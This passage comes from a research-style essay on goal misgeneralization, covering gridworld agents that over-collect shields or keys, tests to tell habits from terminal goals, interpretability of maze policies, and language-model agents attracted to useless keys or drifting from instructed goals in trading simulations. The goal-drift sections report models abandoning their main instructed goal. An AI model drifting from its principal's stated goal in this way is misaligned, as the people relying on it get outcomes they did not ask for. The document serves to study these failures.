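Shah and colleagues observed a second case of excess pursuit, in which lack of training coverage plays an unusually clear role. Their agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20% chance of moving twice on any turn, so the agent can't simply outrun them. Shields earn no reward, but they are useful as long as monsters remain.

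The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, using ten random seeds for each length and at least 3 billion steps per agent. For each length, they discarded the best and worst agents and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and those trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not state counts, so it is hard to say how many extra shields the agents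 trained on short episodes collected.

The reward check rules out a direct reward for shields. The comparison with the random agent shows that the agents trained on short episodes were not merely bumping into shields on their way to something else. Their excess shield collecting also left them with fewer apples, which makes it more informative than the key collector's detours.

However, according to Shah and colleagues, the agents trained on short episodes fell between an agent that always prefers shields and one that wants them only while monsters are present. They had apparently learned some connection between shields and monsters, which is evidence against the view that they valued shields entirely apart from their use. But the curves are averages over eight agents, so the same curve could come from eight agents with a moderate interest in shields, or from four that always pursue them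 and four that pursue them only while monsters are present. Results for each agent would distinguish these cases.

The number of monsters left also gives an exact baseline, which nobody seems to have used. Each collision uses up one shield and one monster, so the agent can't use more shields than there are monsters left. It can carry ten, and any beyond the number of remaining monsters are surplus. Someone with the recorded episodes could plot how eagerly each agent pursues shields against this surplus. An agent that seeks shields for protection and keeps track of the danger should pursue them less as the surplus grows.

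### Whether a gap in training explains the pursuit

Longer training episodes prevented the excess, so the short episodes explain why training did not correct the agent, but not why it collected shields in the first place. A terminalized goal may still be needed to explain that. After the same training, an agent that had never seen a grid without monsters could instead have stood still, wandered about, or collected apples, which had earned it reward throughout training.

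Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal an agent will learn. They say this depends on the inductive biases of the model and training method, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues likewise treat the existence of a proxy as necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. They suggest that agents will tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that, like keys, offer more frequent success.

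Several explanations therefore depend on training having covered the situation inadequately. The agent may have come to want shields for their own sake, it may have had a habit of walking to them, or it may still have wanted them for protection and acted as though monsters might come back. Training could have left any of these in place only because it seldom lowered the agent's reward. Finding the gap in coverage raises the probability of all three. It favors a mistaken expectation over terminalization only if it makes the mistake more likely than the new goal, and the experiments don't measure how likely it makes either.

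If an agent kept collecting shields after long experience of grids without monsters, and clearly gave up apples to do so, it could hardly be expecting monsters to return. The agents that misgeneralized after some 31,000 mazes with surplus keys come closer to this case. But the other 99% of their training had continued to reinforce fetching keys, and collecting the surplus ones may have reduced their reward only slightly, so this is weak evidence that they valued keys as an end.

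Retraining the agent on the missing situations would do little to distinguish the explanations. If an agent trained on short episodes then practised on grids with shields and apples but no monsters, every trip to a shield would take time that it could have spent on apples. Training would therefore discourage the trips whether the agent made them from a mistaken expectation or because it wanted shields. If the excess trips quickly stopped, that would confirm that the gap in training had allowed them, but it wouldn't show what caused them. Shah and colleagues trained new agents on longer episodes rather than retraining the existing ones. Their results show that covering the missing situations can prevent the excess from forming, but not how easily it can be removed.

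A better test would teach the agent that the means is useless without ever penalizing it for pursuing the means. Researchers could give the agents trained on short episodes extra training on long episodes with apples but no monsters or shields. The agents would learn that the monsters stay away, and training could not discourage them from collecting shields because there would be none to collect. The researchers would then put the shields back. An agent that had wanted shields only for protection should now mostly ignore them, while an agent that wanted them for their own sake should go back to collecting them, even if it had to give up apples to do so.

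Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent resumes collecting with probability 0.8 if it has a terminalized goal and 0.2 if it had a mistaken expectation. If these were the only two explanations, seeing it resume would raise the probability of terminalization from 20% to 50%. As with the keys, seeing the agent keep collecting before any such practice hardly changes the odds.

The test needs a control, because practicing with only apples might itself strengthen the agents' preference for apples. A second group of agents could have the same amount of practice without shields but with monsters present. If the preference for shields fell equally in both groups, the change would not be due to learning that the danger was over. In the equivalent practice for the key collector, the agent would start with more keys than there are chests, and there would be no keys on the floor. The episode would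 also have to continue after the last chest, so the agent could learn that a leftover key opens nothing.

Saved copies of the agent from different stages of training could add evidence about its history, which matters for terminalization in the strict sense. If early copies ignored shields when there were no monsters and later copies collected them anyway, the agent's pursuit of shields would have stopped depending on their usefulness. If even the earliest competent copies collected shields regardless, the agent may never have pursued them as a means. Neither result would rule out habit. An agent that had merely learned to walk towards any shield it saw would also resume collecting when the shields came back.

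## Telling a goal from a habit in trained game agents

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. They train someone to perform an action that earns an outcome, then make the outcome worthless. The person stops if the action was goal-directed and carries on if it was a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of this test for machine agents.

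A devaluation test can't distinguish a habit from a terminalized goal. An agent that wants keys only to open chests should stop collecting them once it can see that it has enough for every chest. An agent with a habit will keep collecting, and so will one that wants keys as an end, because it still values extra keys. The mazes with surplus keys were in effect a devaluation test, and the agent kept collecting. That makes it less likely that the agent understood its situation and wanted keys only as a means, but it doesn't favor either of the other two explanations over the other.

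The training method doesn't show whether an agent has a goal or a habit either. Neuroscientists often model habits as model-free learning, which strengthens actions that have led to reward without predicting what they will lead to next. PPO is a model-free method, so on this view all the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have only habits. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts tie habits to repetition instead, and interpretability researchers have found a model-free game agent that learned to plan ahead by searching. We also can't assume that 200 million steps of practice produced habits, because the link between practice and habit is weak, at least in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* reports that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits by training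 healthy people far beyond what learning required, and failed each time.

### Picking up any key in view

A simple rule would explain most of what the key collector did: pick up any key in view, and open any chest in view if you have a key. A commenter on Barnett's proposal predicted this rule for an agent that could see only the 5-by-5 patch of maze around it. If the training mazes never let the agent reach a second key without passing a chest, it will have used its last key by the time it sees another, so picking up every visible key works well. In a maze full of keys, the same rule makes the agent keep collecting the keys it can see, and it never goes looking for chests, although it opens any it passes.

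Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that worked from a picture of the game instead of a small patch. If the picture showed the whole maze, every key was always in view, and the rule had to determine which way to step. Because of the walls, the right first step towards a key may lead away from it. An agent that always stepped towards the nearest key would soon get stuck, but this one reached keys in mazes it had never seen. Its response to a key must therefore have included finding a route.

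This weakens the simplest habit explanation, but not another version of it. Seeing a key may have triggered a general skill at crossing mazes, so that the agent always went to the key but could vary its route. That version is hard to distinguish from terminalization, because an agent that reaches keys by any open route, whether or not they are useful, already does much of what we would expect if keys were an end in themselves. The two explanations then differ only in what they predict about how the agent responds when getting a key has drawbacks, and whether it would use a way of getting keys that doesn't begin with seeing one.

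### Chasing icons

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode chasing the icons of keys it already held, while there were still chests to open. This behaviour fits a habit unusually well.

The agent chased icons of keys it already owned, so a goal of owning keys doesn't explain the chase well. The chase makes more sense if the image of a key triggered the approach wherever it appeared. But an agent that pursued picking up keys as an end in itself could also chase the icons if it mistook them for keys lying in the maze, and training had probably done little to teach its network the difference.

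The persistence seen on video is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. Without a memory, the network had no record that it had already been trying for a hundred steps, so whatever led it to try once would lead it to try again.

The icon chasing is modest evidence for habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that an agent with a habit would sometimes chase icons, and a 15% chance that an agent that values keys as an end would. If these are the only two explanations and terminalization starts with a probability of 20%, the observation lowers it to about 11%. A much larger change would be hard to defend, because the only published measure of how often the agent chased icons is the word "occasionally".

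### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg devised the calculation behind Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Their example is a system that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. They calculate how probable its moves would be if it were a "device", which only reacts, and if it were an "agent", which has a goal.

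A device is a table of reactions. It takes the kind of cell it is facing and the direction it last moved, and looks up the next move. With six kinds of cell and four directions the table has 24 entries, which allows about 280 trillion different tables. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and an error rate ε. With probability 1 − ε it takes a step along a shortest path to its balloon, and otherwise it takes some other step. The method averages the probability of the recorded moves over all devices, then over all goals and error rates. If the two kinds of system were equally likely at the start, then

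P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

Suppose the system walks ten steps to the right along an empty corridor towards the magenta balloon, with the other balloons behind it. An agent heading for magenta makes these moves with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, where ε is its error rate. This averages to 1/11 over all error rates. Only one of the four goals fits, so p_agent is about 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023. For a device, all ten steps use the same table entry. Orseau and colleagues treat every mixture of the four moves in that entry as equally likely beforehand, which gives p_device = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 87%.

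That figure depends heavily on how the calculation models devices. Langosco and colleagues describe a version in which each table entry specifies one move, and the device departs from it at some error rate, as an agent departs from its best path. In that version, p_device for the same walk is also 1/4 × 1/11, and the probability of an agent drops to 50%.

In the published examples, Orseau and colleagues find that running in circles and turning at walls are better explained as the behavior of a device. Going to a balloon is better explained as the behavior of an agent, even by a roundabout route that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. When the system heads for one balloon and then switches to another, the method classifies it as an agent only if the model of agents allows goals to change. This would matter for the key collector, which went mostly for keys and sometimes for chests.

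Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid, assuming that the goal did not change. In the table, a lower −log p means the path is more probable under that explanation.

| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
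| Random steps, joining a memorized route if they cross it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row imitates goal misgeneralization, the third imitates a failure of capability, and the method separates them clearly. But Langosco and colleagues generated each kind of path with a rule they wrote, not with a trained agent, so the result shows that the method can distinguish paths built to be different. They did not publish the same calculation for the key collector.

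The devices in this calculation were also limited to detecting whether the cell in front of them was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. They couldn't follow the rule "go to the nearest key", because they couldn't detect a key three cells away. A system that followed that rule would take short paths to keys, and the method would probably classify it as an agent.

Allowing richer devices creates the opposite problem. A device that could react to the whole picture could reproduce anything the key collector did, because the trained network is itself a fixed mapping from pictures to action probabilities. The result would then depend on the initial probability assigned to complicated devices. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and point out that the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is entirely reactive, yet is much simpler to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights.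 A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. The method therefore measures which description is simpler, and a sophisticated habit can still get a high score for "agent".

### What the critic's estimates can show

It is risky to treat the output of PPO's critic as a record of what the agent values, as an experiment in CoinRun shows. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the end wall, where the coin had always been.

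They then made the end wall permeable. If the agent had pursued what the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall". (Going right regardless of what lies there is also a fair description of a habit.)

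Even if a critic matched the policy perfectly, a high value estimate for a means would not be evidence of terminalization, because a means has value for any agent that expects to use it. Suppose one chest is left, ten steps away, and only one key can open it. With a discount factor of 0.999, having the key is worth about 0.99 chests, and not having it is worth nothing if it is out of reach. An accurate critic must therefore assign the key a high value even if the policy pursues only chests.

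The critic's estimate for a surplus key would be more interesting, since a surplus key adds no value. But training fits the critic to predict reward, so a rise in its estimate there would be a false prediction of reward. That would support the explanation that the agent mistakenly expects the key to be useful, but only if the policy shared the critic's mistake, and the CoinRun agent's policy did not.

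### Looking inside trained agents

If behaviour and value estimates leave the question open, researchers can look for something inside the network that works like a goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

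Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of those was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was shorter, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent weighing the effort of each route should respond to the number of steps instead, because cheese just behind a wall may take a long walk to reach. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit, as a cue would.

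About halfway through the network, the researchers found something more flexible, a set of 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. That layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels, to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze. This gave only partial control, since editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese.

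These edits are evidence against the agent having merely memorized which moves go with which scenes, because it could find a route to a position the researchers had inserted. But the channels seem to encode where the cheese is, and there is no sign that they encode how much the agent wants it. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's response to cheese, the effect was often the same as if the network had not seen any cheese, and adding more of that response did not make the agent seek the cheese more strongly. Training had also rewarded reaching the cheese itself, so the study does not concern a goal that began as a means to something else.

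A similar study of the key collector could bring us closer to an answer. Researchers would look for channels that track keys, then check whether those channels lose their influence over the agent's moves once it has enough keys for the remaining chests. If so, the agent takes account of what keys are for. Otherwise, the study would have located the part of the network that drives key collection even when more keys aren't useful, but we would still have to decide whether to call it a habit or an end.

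A 2025 study looked for instrumental goals in an agent trained to play Craftax, a survival game inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent had about 5 million parameters and trained for a billion steps to complete achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to predict which instrumental goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game state, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually made it obvious what to do next. The accuracy therefore did not show that the network stored a goal. Shifting the network's activity in the directions the probes had found also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

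Changing the weights worked better. The study retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, then transferred some of the changed weights into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on its task. The study interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, since it found no general mechanism for pursuing a goal that could be redirected to a new one.

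This is some evidence that a capable game agent can pursue useful subtasks without representing them as goals. It isn't strong, because linear probes can miss information stored in other ways, and the transferred weights may contain what the copies learned in retraining as well as what the original already had. Craftax also directly rewards many of these subtasks the first time the agent completes them, so even a clear internal goal of hunting cows would not have been a pure case of a means becoming an end.

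### What behaviour can settle

For mathematical reasons, an agent's behaviour may never reveal its goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that maximizes it. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x, and some of those paths go through a square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from y and so choose the shortest paths that include y. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this grid. Similarly, if every key in a game opens a chest, an agent that wants keys may behave just like one that wants what the chests contain.

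New grids can separate them. In one, the agent's route shows that it does value y. In another, it goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11. If the discount factor is γ and the agent stays wherever it arrives, preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 means that

γ⁴R(y) ≥ γ¹¹R(x)

so y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x. With γ at 0.9, that is about 48%. The price the agent pays puts a number on the value of y.

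Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment can recover the whole reward function to any chosen precision, apart from its scale and an added constant. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which the agent switches from one option to the other give the state's value.

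The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward function in every environment, which an agent acting from habit does not do. An experimenter could test for this by checking whether any reward function fits all the agent's choices, other than the trivial one that makes every state equally good. If none does, the agent isn't maximizing any reward over those states. But real agents also make mistakes, so the experimenter would have to decide how much inconsistency to allow. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, consider the assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

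An agent may also misjudge a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an observer can predict without knowing the agent's model of the world. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. Even then, two agents with the same goal can expect different results from a change that training never included, so they may choose differently. Sometimes past behaviour still rules out some decisions, especially if the changed conditions were already common in training. But it can't rule out any decisions if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how.

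Proxy goals make prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues show that if an agent may hold an unknown proxy, and we assume nothing about how it relates to the intended goal, we can't infer anything about what the agent will choose in new conditions. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. An observer can rule out one treatment only by showing that the AI's preference for the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above zero. If the AI's own idea of health agrees with measured good health at least 90% of the time, the observer can show only that the preference is above −0.64 for one treatment and above −0.82 for the other. Knowing that a proxy is close to the intended goal therefore helps, but not enough to predict the choice. Because these results limit what we can conclude from past behaviour, testing a suspected habit requires new experiments.

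### Results that would count against a habit

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a key that is no longer useful, assuming that the agent can see this.

| Change | Keys as a means | Habit | Keys as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual route closes and an unfamiliar one opens | Ignores the key | Repeats the old response or gets stuck | Takes the new route |
| Getting the key has a price | Pays nothing | Pays without regard to the amount | Pays up to a consistent limit |
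| The key's use disappears | Stops | Continues | Continues |

The key collector has already passed an easy version of the route test by reaching keys in unfamiliar mazes. A stricter version would require it to get keys by a method it had never used for that purpose. Researchers could train it to press a switch that opens a door to a chest, in mazes with no keys behind doors, and then put a surplus key behind such a door. The agent should press the switch if it pursues keys as an end, but would have no reason to if it only responds to the sight of them. Failure would be ambiguous, because the agent might not have learned how switches work in general.

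Giving up reward for a key is only limited evidence of a goal, because an agent with a strong habit will also give up reward. It is better evidence against habit if the most an agent will give up for a key stays the same when the loss takes a new form. The cheese-seeking agent responded to how close the cheese looked, which suggests a test. Researchers could place one surplus key right behind a wall, where it looks close but takes forty steps to reach, and another far across an open space, where it takes only fifteen. An agent that weighs the steps required will prefer the second key, and one that responds to apparent nearness will go for the first.

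If the agent stops collecting keys when they are no longer useful, both habit and terminalization become much less likely. If it continues, the interpretation depends on whether it had the information to stop. *EVOKE* (2026) describes a well-controlled test of this kind for agents that receive a stated goal. The test uses 812 pairs of goals. The two goals in each pair share the same situation but call for different actions, and an agent passes only if it chooses correctly for both. The starting agent passed 19.5% of the pairs, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that suited the other goal. That is direct evidence of habit, because the cue stayed the same while the goal changed. The key collector receives no stated goal, but researchers could show it pairs of mazes that have the same walls and keys and differ only in whether any chests are left to open.

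Continued pursuit after further training would be harder to interpret. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after a second stage that no longer rewarded them. The agents also had coherent preferences among objects in new situations, but habits could explain this too, since cues of different strengths would produce a coherent ranking if the strongest cue in view always won. The first stage had rewarded the features of the first goal directly, so the agents were keeping former ends rather than former means. An equivalent experiment on means would train agents first in mazes where keys open chests, then in mazes where chests open without keys, and finally offer them a choice between a key and a chest at varying distances.

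## Useless objects and misplaced subgoals in language-model agents

A language model can pursue a useless means for two reasons that don't apply to a game agent. Its training text describes keys, doors and money, so it may associate an object with success without ever having used one. It also receives its task in words, so the means may come from the prompt rather than from training. An evaluator has to rule out both explanations before treating the pursuit as a sign of terminalization.

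### A useless key in a text maze

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in small mazes made of text symbols. At every step the model saw the whole maze and whether it was carrying a key, reasoned at a low effort setting, and chose one of four moves. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, so the model needed the key. Another set kept the key but had no door, so the key was useless. The last set had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and each maze had an otherwise identical version without the key. The model made 100 attempts in each set (100 pairs in the last), with a limit of 30 moves.

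| | Key opens a door | Door removed | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |

With the door removed, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that objects that look like goals but have no function systematically influence the model. Whether this is excess pursuit depends on how often an agent with no interest in keys would also move towards the key.

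### What chance alone would give

The 17% pickup rate has no baseline. The model picks up the key automatically when it steps on the key's square, so it will collect any key that lies on its path. Suppose that in a hypothetical maze with 40 open squares, a shortest path crosses 8 of them and the key is equally likely to be on any of the 40. An agent that ignored the key and took this path would still collect it in 20% of runs. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the key lay on a shortest path, so 17% could be above or below chance.

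The 75% is hard to interpret because its chance level could be anything from 0 to 100%. In a corridor, an agent can go forwards, go back or bump into a wall. Every step back brings it nearer to the key if it has passed the turning to the key, whatever caused the mistake, but no step back does if the key is still ahead. There were also few mistakes, since the average run had 97.2% optimal moves. The wide spread around that average (about 11 points) suggests that a handful of poor runs contributed most of them.

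Only the two-path design has a control. If the model chose between equal paths at random, it would take the key about half the time, well below the reported 67.3%. The published percentages fit 98 usable pairs (or possibly 49). If there were 98, the model took the key in 66 runs, and random choice would give a result at least that far from half less than once in 1,000 tries.

But even in an empty maze, the model may not choose two equally good routes equally often. It might tend to go right, for instance. The researchers could settle this by counting how often, in the control mazes, the model crossed the square where the key would have been. If it did so in 50% of the control runs, the key added about 17 percentage points, but if it did so in 65%, the key added almost nothing. Arghal and colleagues do not publish this count.

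They do report how much the paired runs overlapped, measured as the number of squares both runs visited divided by the number either visited. The average was 65.6%, which they take as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour. Random choices between the paths would explain the figure just as well. If two runs on the same path overlap completely and two runs on different paths overlap by 30%, random choices give an average of 65% with a standard deviation of 35 points, close to the published spread of 35.8. When the model splits evenly between the paths in the control mazes, half of the pairs will match however strongly the key attracts it, so this measure can't detect the attraction.

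The evidence for a drop in success is no stronger. If the percentages are read the same way, the model reached the goal in 70 of 98 runs with the key and 74 of 98 without it, a difference that chance would often produce. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that the key attracted the model when taking it had no downside, but little evidence that the attraction did any harm.

### Associations, instructions and mistakes

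Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the task. If they are right, the model is reproducing a pattern from texts in which keys are useful to somebody. This would not be terminalization, which requires that keys were once useful to the model itself.

GPT-OSS-20B did badly in mazes with hidden areas, and so did the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking. Arghal and colleagues suspect that such models have not trained on similar problems, and that training on mathematics or code does not carry over to mazes. If they are right, the model would rarely have used a key as a means to a goal, so terminalization was unlikely here to begin with.

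The prompt may also explain why the model goes for the key. It described keys and doors even when the maze had no door, stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door, and included an example maze with both. A model that follows such advice too readily will treat fetching the key as part of the task. When the detour has no penalty, picking up the key is also a sensible precaution for a model that might have misread the maze.

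Any preference for keys also seems to have been weak. The model took the key in 67% of runs when it lay on an equally short path, but in only 17% when collecting it would often have required a detour. The comparison is rough because the mazes differed in other ways, but a model that pursued keys as an important end should have taken detours for them more often.

Some steps towards the key may simply have been errors. In ordinary mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues used the model's internal activity to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it, including its own position and the goal's. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model in a maze where the key did open a door, and describes three cases in which the model correctly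 reported that a direction was blocked but went that way anyway. In another part of the study, the model changed its preferred move six times on average while reasoning about a single step.

Agents may also handle useless objects because of limited ability. *TALES* (2025) includes tests in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with many irrelevant objects and containers. The most successful agents worked out which objects they needed, while weaker ones wasted so many steps on the rest that they failed. Limited ability is enough to explain these failures, without assuming that the weaker agents valued the irrelevant objects.

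### Replacing the key with an unfamiliar object

Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying the object's name, the rules in the prompt and the model's training. The table gives the expected results in mazes where the object has no use.

| Change | Association from text | Rules in the prompt | Terminalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rules about keys from the prompt | Attraction remains | Attraction fades | Attraction remains |
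| Give the key's rules to an object with a meaningless name | No attraction | Attraction | Little or no attraction |
| Train the model to use a meaningless object, then test it without rules | No attraction | No attraction | Attraction |

Similar changes already appear in tests of game-playing models. *TextAtari* (2025) includes prompts without familiar game terms, and *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses three games with the same decisions but different stories. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) replaces ordinary names in its text games with invented syllables. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well with both kinds of name on one family of tasks and slightly better with the invented names on another. The games' rules are deliberately unrelated to real-world associations, so familiar names could mislead the model. The result suggests that researchers can remove a name's associations without making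 the task too hard.

The last row of the table describes the most informative test. The researchers would invent two objects and train the model in mazes where one object opens barriers and the other does nothing, with both appearing equally often. They would train a second copy of the model with the roles reversed. They would then remove all the barriers and offer both copies a choice between the two objects on equally short paths. If each copy favoured the object that had opened barriers in its own training, neither the objects' names nor the pretraining text could explain the preference.

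A habit or a mistaken belief could still explain the result, so this test would need the same safeguards as the shield and key tests. The agent would first practice without the objects, and then be able to reach them only by an unfamiliar or disadvantageous route.

*EvoBelief* (2026) comes close to providing a means that was once useful but no longer is. In its mazes, the red key matches the door's colour but never works. A blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes, and then, without announcement, only a green key does. In one example, the agent had confirmed by episode 26 that the green key worked, and planned accordingly from then on. Counting how often an agent still fetched the blue key after confirming this would measure its attachment to the old means. But such an agent may learn only by recording rules about the game. If so, a lingering preference for the blue key would show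 that it had failed to update its rules, not that training had given it a new goal.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

In the maze, the suspected goal competes with the one in the prompt. A prompt can also introduce an instrumental goal by telling the model to pursue something temporarily. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied what happens after such an instruction as part of their work on goal drift, in which an agent told to pursue one goal shifts to another. They hoped to find early signs of terminalization, which they call "intrinsification".

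Their agent manages a fictional investment fund. Each step is a quarter of a year, in which the agent receives a budget and news, checks companies' emissions, and buys or sells stocks. Its instructions set a main goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing emissions. The fast-growing stocks are all heavy emitters, so the agent can't pursue both goals at once. In some runs, emails and news articles urge it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

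In the goal-switching condition, the main goal is to minimize emissions, but the agent must first maximize profit until the fund reaches $5 billion. According to the instructions, a fund of this size can make larger environmental investments, so profit is explicitly a means to the main goal. The agent has to notice for itself when the fund passes the threshold, then switch to low-emission stocks and sell the others. The researchers set the first phase in advance to last between 2 and 64 quarters, then observed the agent for 10 more.

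They measured drift in two ways, each by comparison with an agent that had pursued the main goal from the start:

- Drift through action is the shortfall in the share of available money that the agent puts into the right stocks. If the comparison agent invests 80% of it there and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the excess share of the final portfolio that remains in the wrong stocks.

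Pressure alone was enough to cause drift when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the main goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent that the main goal was its only goal, reduced the drift significantly in all four models tested. But the competing goal was not a means in these runs, since nobody had told the agent that it would serve the main one.

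The goal-switching runs used the firmer prompt throughout, and drift still grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku put almost all its new money into the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, some of which included pressure, and showed only minimal drift through inaction after 64 quarters.

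An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake should keep buying profitable stocks. Only GPT-4o mini's continued buying resembles an instrumental goal that has become terminal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour looks like inertia, because it bought low-emission stocks but kept its old holdings, so it had apparently changed its goal without fully acting on the change.

Arike and colleagues tested why drift grew. When they replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They also replaced the agent's own messages with random strings. The more of these the model had in its context, the less it did its task, as if it were continuing the pattern. They call the evidence that models copy earlier behaviour only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift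 were not statistically significant.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments with models from 2024 and 2025. They added a condition in which each newer model took over from GPT-4o mini partway through, with the record of the weaker model's drift in its context. Their goal-switching runs reversed the roles, making low emissions the temporary goal and profit the main one.

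| Condition | Kept or regained the main goal | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure towards low emissions | All newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after 30 quarters of drift under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash; the thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered only partly |
| Switching goals after 32 quarters of its own | Most newer models, with low drift by the end | GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
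| Taking over after GPT-4o mini's switch at 16 quarters | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | The other newer models, to varying degrees |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini's switch at 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 | The other newer models, to varying degrees |

Menon and colleagues publish most of these results as curves, which show averages over ten runs or fewer, and the runs of a single model often differed widely. They score drift by the current portfolio:

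drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total

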